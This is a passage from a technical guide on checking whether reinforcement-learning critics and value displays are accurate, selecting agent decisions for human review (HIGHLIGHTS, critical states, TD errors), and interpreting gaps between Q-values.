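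This happens because the target is the critic's own earlier estimate plus an estimated advantage, so the critic can match the target closely while both are far from the true value. Agents trained without a critic still earned almost ten times less reward, so a critic can evidently be useful for training even when its values are too inaccurate to display.

These were small networks from 2018, but later work on much larger ones found something similar. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, studied critics for language models that solve mathematics problems. By the standard measure, explained variance, the critics looked well trained:

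$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

G is the return and V is the prediction. A perfect critic scores 1, and these critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9. However, a critic that predicts every return exactly 0.3 too high also scores 1, because a constant error has zero variance.

Kazemnejad and colleagues built a reference by running 256 continuations from each reasoning step of a seven-billion-parameter model and averaging the results. The critic's value came within 0.05 of the reference at most 65% of the time, and it often rated hopeless partial answers as promising and vice versa. The reference is slightly noisy, but where the true chance of success is one half, a perfect critic would miss by more than 0.05 only about one time in nine, far too rarely to explain a miss rate of at least 35%.

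### Actions the agent did not take

Running the policy produces returns only for the actions the agent takes. If a display gives "left" 0.7 and "right" 0.6 and the agent goes left, the episode provides no evidence about whether the 0.6 is accurate. To test it, the reviewer must restore the same state, force the agent to go right, let the policy choose the later actions, and average the returns over many repetitions.

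This usually requires a simulator that can save its state at any moment and reload it later, because nobody can put a real robot and its surroundings back exactly as they were. The saved state has to include everything that affects the future, including timers and the state of the random number generator.

Text is an exception because a language model's state is the question plus what it has written so far, so feeding the partial answer back in restores it. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this to sample five possible next steps from the same point and check whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did hardly better than picking at random, even though its values accounted for most of the variation in returns.

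In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on newer models, again with 256 continuations per state. They compared a standard critic with one that also reads other attempts at the same question, each marked right or wrong. The first three rows give figures for the last position tested in each answer.

| Test | Standard critic | Critic shown other attempts |
|---|---|---|
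| Mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Ranks a successful attempt above a failed one | 78% | 94% |
| Picks the best of several states (0% is chance) | 15% | 50% |
| Correlation with true step-to-step changes, main reasoning steps | near 0 | about 0.2 |

The last row applies directly to value curves. The standard critic's rises and dips between reasoning steps were almost unrelated to real gains and losses, so a reviewer using them to find the step where the answer went wrong would mostly have been reading noise. Even the better critic tracked these changes only weakly. All of these tests used training questions, so performance on new ones may be worse. The better critic also needs other attempts that someone has marked, which limits it to questions with a known or checkable answer.

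The most thorough test of untaken actions used simulated firefighting. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained teams of eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft), each with 20 possible actions per step. The critic estimates the team's return for each action one agent could take, and these estimates give each action an advantage, which Moghaddasi calls "credit". Moghaddasi measured the true advantage by reloading a moment in the simulator, trying all 20 actions, and running the episode to its end 16 times per action.

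Fire spreads at random in this simulator, and that randomness can affect the outcome far more than one crew's decision. Moghaddasi therefore gave all 20 actions the same random events in each repetition. In a separate single-step test, comparing actions under different random events made the variance of the measured effect 934 times larger. Other branching tests should also use the same random events for every action.

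Four trained critics predicted the team's return very well, with R² (the share of variation they accounted for) between 0.91 and 0.95. Their advantages were inaccurate, with 9 to 16 times the error that would result from giving every action an advantage of zero. Averaging more repetitions, at earlier moments in the fires, raised this ratio to between 20 and 42, because noise inflated the measured advantages less. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases tested per critic, all 20 actions led to the same return in every repetition, yet the critic still rated some actions above others.

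The return depends mostly on the state of the fire, which is the same for all 20 actions, so a critic can score highly using the fire's state alone, without taking the action into account. Similarly, in the corridor, an error of 0.02 would barely show on a plot of predicted against achieved returns, but it could reverse the ranking of forward and back.

In the branching test, the advantages measured with 16 repetitions were about as large as their noise. For one critic, even 256 repetitions per action were not enough to determine which action was best. Moghaddasi therefore grades the size of the advantages but draws no conclusion about their order.

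Without a simulator, a developer can use fitted-Q evaluation, which fits a new critic to recorded data to estimate how well a given policy would do. *Mulligan* tried this on 16 earlier robot policies, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with measured success. But in a comparison of candidates for the nut-threading task, the estimates ranged only from 0.487 to 0.503, about the spread that changing the random seed would produce. The method can help weed out bad policies, but it couldn't distinguish between close ones. It also checks one learned estimate against another.

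### Taking the highest of several noisy estimates

Some errors have a predictable direction. Suppose a state offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate is off by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased. The highest of the ten still averages about 1.54, because choosing the highest means choosing the luckiest error. For m actions the expected maximum is

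$$\mathbb{E}[\max_a Q(s,a)] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, m\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{m-1}\, dx$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Two actions give 0.56.

A display that uses the highest Q-value as the state value inherits this inflation directly. Q-learning makes it worse, because the training target contains the same maximum, and each inflated estimate feeds into the estimate for the state before it. If taking the maximum adds b at every step of a task that never ends, the total inflation B settles where B = γ(B + b), so

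$$B = \frac{\gamma b}{1 - \gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.01 per step builds up to 0.99. In a task where the only reward is 1, that would nearly double the value of a guaranteed success.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that the problem doesn't depend on normal noise. If the true values of m actions are equal, the errors add up to zero and their mean square is C, the highest estimate must be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1 that is a third, and typical errors do more damage than this minimum.

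They then measured the effect in deep Q-networks trained on 49 Atari games. During training, they averaged the highest Q-value over long stretches of play. Afterwards, they ran the best policy and averaged the discounted return it achieved from the states it visited. Comparing the two averages is the test above with a single bin. The networks overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that the plots needed a logarithmic scale, and the agents' scores fell as the estimates rose sharply.

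Overestimation doesn't always make the policy worse. The network played Pong perfectly even though its value estimates were slightly too high. Overestimation harms the policy when it raises the values of some actions more than those of others.

Their remedy, Double DQN, lets one network pick the next action and another put a value on it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

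Here θ stands for the current network's weights and θ⁻ for those of an older copy. If the current network picks an action because it overestimates that action's value, the older copy may not make the same error. The estimates came much closer to the achieved returns. The median score across the games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

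An older copy of the same network shares many of its errors, though, so the correction is only partial. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates. They trained two Q-functions on different samples of experience and used each to evaluate the other's choices. This reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 games. A reviewer should still run the test on any agent of this family, even one designed to reduce overestimation.

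### Untried actions and unfamiliar states

A critic gets direct feedback only about the actions the agent takes, which in the firefighting simulator means one of 20 at each moment. Moghaddasi proves that, if the critic can represent any function, fitting the returns of the chosen actions doesn't constrain the values of the others. A real network estimates those values by generalising from other moments, and it may do so badly. Each of the four critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although these have very different abilities. Untrained critics did the same, so the similarity probably came from the network's design rather than from training.

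Missing data also inflates the maximum estimated value. Van Hasselt and colleagues set up a small problem in which ten actions have identical true values in every state. They fitted a separate curve to exact values for each action, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The highest curve was still above the true value almost everywhere, because at least one action was overestimated in most states. More flexible curves passed through every known point but had larger errors in the gaps between them.

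While it is still learning, an agent can correct an overestimated Q-value by trying the action and getting a lower return than predicted, unless it learns only from recorded data. For either kind of agent, a display could show beside each bar how often the training data contained that action in similar states, so that users can identify high values that warrant suspicion because they are based on almost no data.

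Whole states can also be unfamiliar to a critic, as the space beyond the end wall was in CoinRun. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their critic's error grew as an answer went on. They suspect that the critic can partly rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, but that later steps vary too much.

Disagreement between several networks gives a partial warning that the displayed values may be inaccurate. A developer can train five critics, for example, from different starting weights and display the spread of their estimates along with the average. The estimates should roughly agree where all five critics were trained on plenty of data, but may not where there was none. Averaging also reduces the inflation caused by taking the maximum. If the five networks' errors were independent, the figure for ten actions would fall from 1.54 to 1.54/√5, or about 0.69.

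The errors are rarely independent, because the networks usually share their data and design. The two Q-functions of Nagarajan and colleagues also share most of one network, and their separate parts start from the same weights, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a value is accurate. A wide spread is a good reason to distrust a value, but a narrow spread shows only that the networks give similar estimates.

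### AlphaGo's estimate in game 4

The best-known public example of a value display going wrong comes from a Go match in Seoul in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's value network estimated the program's chance of winning from any position. AlphaGo won the first three games and was doing well in the fourth until Lee played an unexpected move, the 78th of the game. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79 and that Lee won by resignation after 180 moves.

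Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he just meant the output of its value network (WGBH, *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). That output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87". During those eight moves, anyone watching the number would have believed that AlphaGo was comfortably ahead.

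A loss after a forecast of 70% doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong, since three in ten such games should be lost. The forecast's sudden collapse is better evidence of an error, together with DeepMind's own judgement that the decisive mistake had come eight moves earlier. However, in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, Garlock (2016) reports that Redmond, a top professional who commented on the match, went through the game again and concluded that Lee's move didn't work. If he was right, AlphaGo still had a good position before its reply. A high value at that point was then fair for a player who would find the correct answer, but AlphaGo did not find it.

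AlphaGo went on to win the match 4–1 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*), so its values must have been sound in most positions. A calibration plot over thousands of ordinary games could have looked excellent despite this weakness, because rare situations have little effect on a bin's average. Reviewers should deliberately collect unusual situations, for example by having people try to beat the agent with odd moves, and plot them separately.

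### Accurate values of the wrong reward

A critic can pass all the tests above and still mislead an auditor, because the tests compare its predictions with the reward the designer specified. If that reward favors the wrong behavior, an accurate value will be high when the agent is about to perform that behavior well.

The firefighting study contains a mild example. One reward that Moghaddasi tried, the "local reward", gives an agent credit for each cell of the map that it treats on or next to a burning cell, even when the treatment saves nothing in that step. If two crews treat the same cell in the same way, both receive the reward, although the second has contributed nothing. An accurate critic would predict the reward for both crews, and the display would show both as productive.

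Moghaddasi compared it with a reward for the burning that each agent's treatment prevents in that step, measured by replaying the step without the treatment. The comparison used a burn score, which averages how long each cell burned, up to a cap. Agents trained on the local reward scored 24.7%, against 20.9% for the others, and did worse in all eight pairs of runs. After two rule changes, to how crews get water and where they may start a firebreak, the scores fell to 17.5% and 11.3%, but the gap between them widened.

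The study measured how the agents performed but did not test the accuracy of the local reward's critic, so the two productive crews are inferred from how the reward works. The local reward was useful for training, and it beat a reward shared by the whole team, which led to a score of 26.6%, but it was a poor measure of success. A reviewer can look for this kind of mismatch by recording the outcome the designer cares about, such as the burn score, in the same test episodes and plotting the predicted values against that as well.

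## Choosing which decisions to review

A computer can run calibration tests over thousands of episodes, but a person still has to judge whether individual decisions make sense. At ten seconds each, reviewing 10,000 decisions would take almost 28 hours. A reviewer therefore needs a rule for picking a few dozen, and the rules below all use the agent's own values.

### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pick the states where, according to the agent's Q-values, the choice of action makes the most difference. They define the importance of a state as

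$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Their program builds a short video while the agent plays:

1. Compute I(s) at every step, and keep the last 40 states in memory.
2. Keep a running list of the five most important states so far. If the list is full, a new state must beat the lowest score on it, and the state with that score drops out.
3. Ten steps after adding a state, save the 40 states in memory as its clip. The clip shows the 29 states before the decision, the decision itself and the ten states after it.
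4. Consider no new state until 50 steps after the last addition, so that clips don't overlap.
5. Stop after 50 games and show the five clips.

The 50-step wait can cause a clip to end before the most important moment. As a ghost closes in on Pac-Man, importance may rise for 20 steps in a row, but the program adds the first state important enough for the list and ignores the later ones. A developer can avoid this by recording the games first and sorting the states afterwards.

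The five clips may also be nearly identical. To reduce this repetition, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state on the list and replaces that state only if the new one is more important.

Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned ten cents if they chose the better one. In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random moments, and clips from the start of play.

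The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if random clips led to the right choice 60% of the time, HIGHLIGHTS would do so 78% of the time. The advantage was statistically significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. Auditors who watch an agent from the start until time runs out could be misled in the same way.

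A second experiment with 48 people added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. With its clips, the odds of a right choice were 5.2 times as high as with random clips, compared with 3.1 times for the basic method. The two versions differed significantly only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved their choices over random clips for one pair of agents, but it didn't make them more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers can't tell what a summary leaves out. The task was also easier than an audit in one respect, because participants only had to say which of two agents was better. The study doesn't show that they would have found a particular fault in either agent.

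### Worst, average or second-best

The importance score depends heavily on the worst action. The table compares it with two other scores that researchers have used.

| Q-values in the state | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 4.9, 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.37 | 0.1 |
| 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.67 | 4.0 |

HIGHLIGHTS scores the state in the top row 20 times as high as the one below it, although the two best actions differ by 0.1 in both. The difference comes entirely from an action with a Q-value of 1.0, which an agent that always picks the highest Q-value would never take. A car on a motorway can always steer into the barrier, so nearly every moment of the drive would score highly. A reviewer can still use the score to find states where a mistake would do serious harm, but not to judge whether the agent was close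 to making one.

Errors in the Q-values also raise the importance score, and they raise it more when there are more actions. In the earlier example, where the actions are equally good but the estimates are noisy, the average importance would be 1.13 with two actions, 2.06 with four and 2.97 with nine. A junction in Pac-Man's maze would therefore tend to score higher than a corridor, even if the choice of action didn't matter in either place.

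In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to an Atari version of the game with nine actions. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, and because the agents lacked experience with them, the Q-values of those actions could be arbitrarily low. This made the worst action unreliable for comparison, so they used the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions instead.

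That score has a different weakness. "Left" and "up-left" often do the same thing in this game, so both might have a Q-value of 5.0 while every other action leads into a ghost. The gap would be zero, and the rule would skip a decision that matters a great deal. Merging actions with the same effect before computing the score would fix this. (Even a real gap close to zero can deserve attention, for reasons that belong with the reading of gaps.)

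Huber and colleagues then tested whether the clips work better with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the image that contributed most to the agent's choice. They trained one agent on the normal game score, one only on eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Each of 133 participants saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without the maps, and picked the better agent in each of three pairs.

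| Clips | Right choices without maps | Right choices with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

Guessing would give 50%, so random clips alone barely helped. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than random clips when neither had maps, but not when both did. Adding maps made no significant difference in either row.

Participants also had to name the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right answers and losing points for wrong ones. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV led to clearly higher scores both without maps (2.5 versus 1.5) and with them (2.55 versus 0.73). Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of moments mattered more than the added highlighting, and these results support that conclusion.

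### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. They score a state by subtracting its average Q-value from its best one, the formula PolicyExplainer later used to rank states. With an average, one terrible action counts for less when there are many harmless ones. This helps in their driving task, where they divided the steering range into 200 actions.

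Huang and colleagues also give a version that needs no Q-values. It selects states where the policy has low entropy, meaning that it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. However, an agent trained only to maximise return may settle on a single action in each state, which makes every state look critical. They used a training method that also rewards randomness, so the agent commits to an action only where the choice matters. Even so, they found the Q-value version more reliable.

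They ran each driving policy for 10,000 steps and kept the most critical 10% of states. They grouped these into ten clusters by how the network represents them, and showed the most critical state from each. The user then looks for a wrong action in a critical state, a harmless state that the agent treats as critical, and a critical state that is missing from the set.

People are bad at noticing when critical states are missing. In a study with 72 participants, Huang and colleagues made up sets of critical states for the game of Pong and put one deliberate fault in most of them. Participants' trust fell sharply when a set showed a wrong action, but it did not fall significantly when a set had no example of the paddle having to move up for a ball, even though such a gap suggests that the agent would miss those balls.

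The main study used two driving policies that crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the weaker one failed in a few simple situations. Sixty people saw critical states, random states or one minute of driving, then rated how likely they were to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the weaker policy.

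However, people who saw critical states were less likely than the other groups to take control in critical situations, whichever policy was driving. So a display can help people rank two agents and still raise their trust in the worse one.

### Drops and surprises in the value curve

A critic that estimates only V can't supply any of the Q-value scores, but a reviewer can still search its curve for sudden drops. V also falls when the agent collects a reward it expected, as the Seaquest example showed, so picking the steps with the largest drops would fill the list with successes.

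The temporal-difference error, written δ_t for step t, corrects for this by including the reward. Suppose V falls from 2 to 1 and γ is 0.99. If the agent received a reward of 1 on that step, the error is 1 + 0.99 − 2 = −0.01, so the result was close to what the agent had estimated. If it received no reward, the error is −1.01, and the step is worth reviewing.

There is a good reason to rank steps by this error. Over an episode that runs to its end, the discounted errors add up to exactly the amount by which the forecast missed:

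$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \delta_{t+k} = G_t - V(s_t)$$

When the temporal-difference errors are added up over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping, and only the rewards and the first value remain. Large errors therefore show where most of the difference between the first value and the actual return arose.

A large negative temporal-difference error can mean that the agent acted badly, that it had bad luck, or that the earlier value was too high. If the agent did make a mistake, it may have come well before the value dropped. In the game AlphaGo lost, the value fell sharply eight moves after the decisive mistake, so a clip that began at the drop would have missed it. Large positive errors are also worth reviewing, especially if nothing good has visibly happened.

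Reviewers can also use the curve's peaks and troughs to choose decisions. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) search an agent's history for several kinds of notable moment and turn them into video clips. These include local maxima, where every possible next state has a lower value than the current one, and local minima, where every possible next state has a higher value.

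If the values are positive and accurate, a local maximum can occur only where the agent's best action is about to earn a reward. If that action earned no reward, the next state would be worth slightly more than the current one, because future reward would be one step closer. A local maximum with no reward after it therefore suggests an error in the values. Sequeira and Gervasio found in a user study that people needed clips chosen by a variety of measures to understand an agent's strengths and limitations, which is a reason not to rely on any single rule.

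### Flagging conflicts on a dashboard

Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022), in *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, built these ideas into a dashboard called XRL-DINE. They demonstrated it on an agent that manages a simulated web application by adding or removing servers and adjusting how much optional content users get. The agent keeps separate Q-values for user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, and picks the action with the highest total.

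The dashboard marks peaks and troughs, which requires a second network to predict where each action would lead. It also flags a decision when the Q-values for at least one goal differ by more than a set threshold and are highest for an action the agent didn't take. For about a dozen steps, for example, adding servers had the highest Q-value for revenue, but the agent took other actions.

Feit and colleagues called this flag "Important Interaction", and a later paper by largely the same team renamed it "Uncertain Action". "Goals in conflict" would be a better label, because the flag depends on whether different actions score best on different goals, not on how close the agent's decision was. Suppose adding a server scores 2 on revenue and 0 on satisfaction, while doing nothing scores 0 and 10. The totals are 2 and 10, so doing nothing wins by a wide margin, but the dashboard can still flag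 the decision because adding a server scores higher on revenue. If the totals were 5.0 and 4.9 and the same action scored slightly higher on every goal, the dashboard would not flag the decision.

The number of flags also depends on the threshold. By changing the threshold, Feit and colleagues could move the share of steps flagged, across 62,000 steps, from almost zero to 100%. A reviewer who sees many flags should check the threshold before worrying about the agent.

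In the later paper, *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) gave the dashboard to 54 software engineers, mostly students and researchers. The engineers answered eight multiple-choice questions about what the agent did and why. On average they got 76% right, ranging from 61% to 94% depending on the question. Only 22 of them correctly answered the control questions, which checked that they had understood the instructions.

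The study had no comparison group. Metzger and colleagues argue that engineers without the dashboard could only have guessed, so the comparison would have been unfair. That may be true, but they could have given a second group the same dashboard with flags at random steps. The study also covered just 21 steps at a fixed threshold, so it tested whether people can read the display. It is still unknown whether the flags pick out the right moments from thousands.

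### What the rules miss

Some serious situations get low importance scores. If the Q-values are −9.0, −9.1 and −9.2, every action is already bad and the importance is only 0.2. The decision that led to this state may have come much earlier. A reviewer can list the states with the lowest V and trace each one back to the last point where a good action was still available.

Selecting single steps with large temporal-difference errors also misses errors that build up slowly. If an agent in the corridor starts ten steps from the goal and steps back ten times on the way, it needs 30 steps to get there. This lowers its return from 0.904 to 0.740, but no single step has a temporal-difference error larger than 0.02. Adding up the errors over a window of 20 or 50 steps would reveal the problem. Ranking whole episodes by how far the return fell short of the forecast would also reveal it.

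The hardest cases are states whose values are wrong. A driving agent that has never learned to stop at red lights might assign almost the same Q-value to braking and driving on, so the red light would score close to zero and would not appear in any clip. Amir and Amir note that weak agents may fail to recognise the states people consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents, which helps only if the other agents have learned to recognise those states.

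A list of the top five scores out of 10,000 will also tend to include states whose scores are high by mistake, just as the highest of ten noisy Q-values tends to be an overestimate.

### Adding a random sample

A random sample doesn't depend on the agent's values, so it can include a red light that the agent considers unimportant. If a fault affects a share p of all decisions, the chance that n random ones include at least one example is

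$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a reviewer checks 30 randomly chosen decisions, the chance of including at least one affected by a fault is 96% when the fault affects one decision in ten, 26% when it affects one in 100, and 3% when it affects one in 1,000. These percentages apply to independent decisions, so the reviewer should take each one from a different episode.

Reviewers can estimate how common mistakes are only from the decisions they picked at random, because the highest-scoring decisions don't represent the thousands of others. Five mistakes among 30 random decisions suggest a rate of about one in six, although anything from 6% to 35% would be compatible with that result.

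Huang and colleagues suggest showing additional states, critical or not, to correct people's understanding of an agent. Amir and Amir want summaries to convey how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give a dramatic clip too much weight. Neither team tested combining random selection with value-based selection. Random clips alone did badly in both teams' studies and in Huber and colleagues' work, and they will usually miss rare disasters. They should therefore supplement the value-based rules rather than replace them.

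A reviewer with time for 60 clips might choose 30 at random and split the rest between clips with large Q-value differences and clips with large temporal-difference errors. It would be sensible to shuffle the clips and hide how each was chosen until the reviewer has judged it, because people may look harder for mistakes in a clip labelled "important".

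## Reading the gap between two actions

The rules in the previous section favour decisions where the Q-values differ widely, so the reviewer sees decisions with similar Q-values mostly in the random sample. When a display shows 0.82 for one action and 0.80 for another, the choice may hardly matter. But the same two numbers can also appear when the agent is about to fail completely, when one of the actions is a dangerous gamble, or when the estimates are too rough to rank the actions.

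### The price of one deviation

A Q-value assumes that the agent takes one particular action and then goes back to its policy. The action gap is therefore the price of a single deviation. In the corridor, 20 steps from the goal and with γ = 0.99, the value of walking forward is 0.99^20, or 0.818. One step back makes the journey two steps longer, so the gap is

$$0.818 \times (1 - 0.99^2) = 0.818 \times (1 - 0.9801) \approx 0.016$$

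That is 2% of the value. The figure is right only for an agent that steps back once and then walks straight to the goal.

The gap also depends on how well the agent acts afterwards. Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) describes a row of states with a goal at one end, where one action leads towards the goal and the other two lead away from it. An agent that picks among them at random needs about 10^15 steps to cross a row of 50 states. At γ = 0.99, its values at the far end are practically zero, and so are the gaps between its actions, because its random moves soon undo any step in the right direction. If the agent always took the right action, its value there would be about 0.6.

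Kakade and Langford point out that zero is an accurate estimate of the size of a small policy gradient, the signal some methods use to improve a policy, but gives no information about its direction. The same is true of a small gap between two actions' Q-values. Early in training, near-equal Q-values may mean only that the agent can't yet make use of a good move.

### Adding up repeated mistakes

An agent that takes the wrong action once will often take it again in the next state. Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma gives the total expected return lost through these repeated mistakes. Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) derives the lemma one step at a time.

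Let V and A be the state values and advantages of the policy on the display, and let Ṽ be the value of some other policy that the agent follows instead. For the first step,

$$\tilde V(s_0) - V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,\big(\tilde V(s_1) - V(s_1)\big)\big]$$

The advantage covers the first action, on the assumption that the agent then returns to the displayed policy. The other term corrects for the fact that it doesn't return. That term is the same kind of difference one step later, so the equation applies to it again, and so on to the end of the episode:

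$$\tilde V(s_0) - V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k A(s_k,a_k)\Big]$$

The total difference is the discounted sum of the advantages of the actions the agent takes, averaged over episodes in which it follows the other policy.

Suppose the agent in the corridor steps back every time, and the corridor has no end behind it. The advantage of stepping back from a cell T steps from the goal is −0.99^T(1 − 0.99²). After k steps back, the agent is 20 + k steps out, so the sum is

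$$-\sum_{k \ge 0} 0.99^k \cdot 0.99^{20+k}\,(1 - 0.99^2) = -0.99^{20} \approx -0.818$$

The agent loses everything, as it must, because it never arrives. Yet no single step in the sum costs more than 0.016.

| Behaviour from 20 steps out | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 0.82 | 0 |
| Back once, then forward | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Back ten times, then forward | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Wrong way on a random 30% of steps | 0.61 | 0.21 |
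| Random direction on every step | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Always back | 0 | 0.82 |

If each action loses at most g, the total loss can't exceed g/(1 − γ), which is 100g at γ = 0.99. In the corridor, the total is only 50 times the first gap, because the gaps shrink as the agent moves away from the goal.

The multiplier can be much smaller. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) imagine an agent that can either eat cake for a reward of 1 or abstain for a reward of 0. Each time it eats, it has a 50% chance of entering a bad state permanently. The penalty there is set so that eating once and then abstaining lowers the agent's expected return by ε overall. Eating at every opportunity lowers it by ε/(1 − γ/2), or about 2ε at γ = 0.99, because the agent soon enters the bad state and then has no more choices to make.

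The simulated bicycle in the same paper is more like the corridor example. The agent makes a decision every hundredth of a second and has to keep its balance while riding to a goal one kilometre away, which typically takes 50,000 steps or more. Bellemare and colleagues stored the Q-values on a coarse grid, and with the standard update, the bicycle circled the goal forever under early policies. They attribute the difficulty partly to how little each step contributes to eventual success, so a display would probably have shown nearly equal Q-values for the actions at step after step while the bicycle circled.

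To apply the lemma, a reviewer also has to add up the advantages in the states that the deviating agent visits, and recordings of a good policy may not contain those states. In the corridor, such recordings cover the 20 cells in front of the agent, while an agent that keeps stepping back spends all its time in the cells behind, where the gaps happen to be smaller. For a robot that drifts towards a staircase, the gaps would be larger, and the average gap in the recordings would understate the danger.

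### Agents with widened gaps

Bellemare and colleagues changed the update so that an action that leaves the agent in the same state, or the same grid cell, counts as if the agent would repeat it. With this update, the bicycle reached the goal much earlier in training. They also studied a more general method, advantage learning, which the researcher Leemon Baird had proposed. It lowers the training target for each action by a fraction α of that action's current shortfall:

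$$\text{new target} = \text{ordinary target} - \alpha\,[\,V(s) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The best action has no shortfall, so its value stays the same. Once exact values converge, every other action's shortfall has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, the corridor gap of 0.016 would appear as 0.16, although one step back reduces the return by no more than before.

Training an agent to have wider gaps between its Q-values can improve its performance, because it then takes a larger error to change which action ranks highest. On 60 Atari games, replacing the standard update of a deep Q-network with advantage learning, which widens the gaps, led to significantly higher scores in 37 and a lower score in one. But the widened gaps no longer equal the expected return lost by deviating once. A reviewer should ask whether the developers used a method of this kind and, if so, multiply the gaps by 1 −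 α. This correction is only approximate with a neural network.

### Shorter time steps, smaller gaps

An agent that acts more often has smaller gaps, even on the same task. Suppose the agent in the corridor acts twice as often and moves half a cell each time. The designer also takes the square root of the discount factor, so that rewards lose weight at the same rate per second. A wrong move now wastes half as much time, so the gap falls by half. Time in the table is measured in original steps.

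| Time between decisions | Value of walking forward | Gap | Gap divided by time | Loss from always going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.0163 | 0.0163 | 0.818 |
| 1/2 | 0.818 | 0.0082 | 0.0164 | 0.818 |
| 1/10 | 0.818 | 0.0016 | 0.0164 | 0.818 |

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove the general result. For a time step δt and a reward rate r,

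$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta t + \gamma^{\delta t}\, V(s'), \qquad s' \approx s + F(s,a)\,\delta t$$

where F(s,a) is the speed and direction in which action a moves the state. The action affects only the two terms multiplied by δt. As δt shrinks, all the Q-values in a state therefore approach V(s), and in continuous time they would be identical and couldn't rank the actions at all.

A trained network's errors don't shrink in proportion to the gaps. If the error in the difference between two Q-values is typically 0.005, the corridor gap is three times the error at the original speed but only a third of it when the agent acts ten times as often. Tallec and colleagues found that deep Q-learning, and a related method for continuous actions, collapsed at small time steps. The trouble comes from approximation, since exact Q-values still rank the actions correctly at any step length above zero. *ACERAC*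 (2021), a later paper on fine time steps, therefore slightly overstates the finding when it describes it as proof that methods based on Q-values can't work once the steps are short enough.

The remedy is also Baird's idea. The agent learns V(s) separately from the advantage divided by the time step:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \delta t\, A_{\delta t}(s,a)$$

The fourth column of the table shows that this rescaled advantage approaches a useful limit as the time steps get shorter. *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* (Harmon, Baird and Klopf, 1994) describes a test of an early version on a simulated contest between two continuously moving players. The early version converged whatever the length of the time step, while Q-learning failed to converge as the steps became short.

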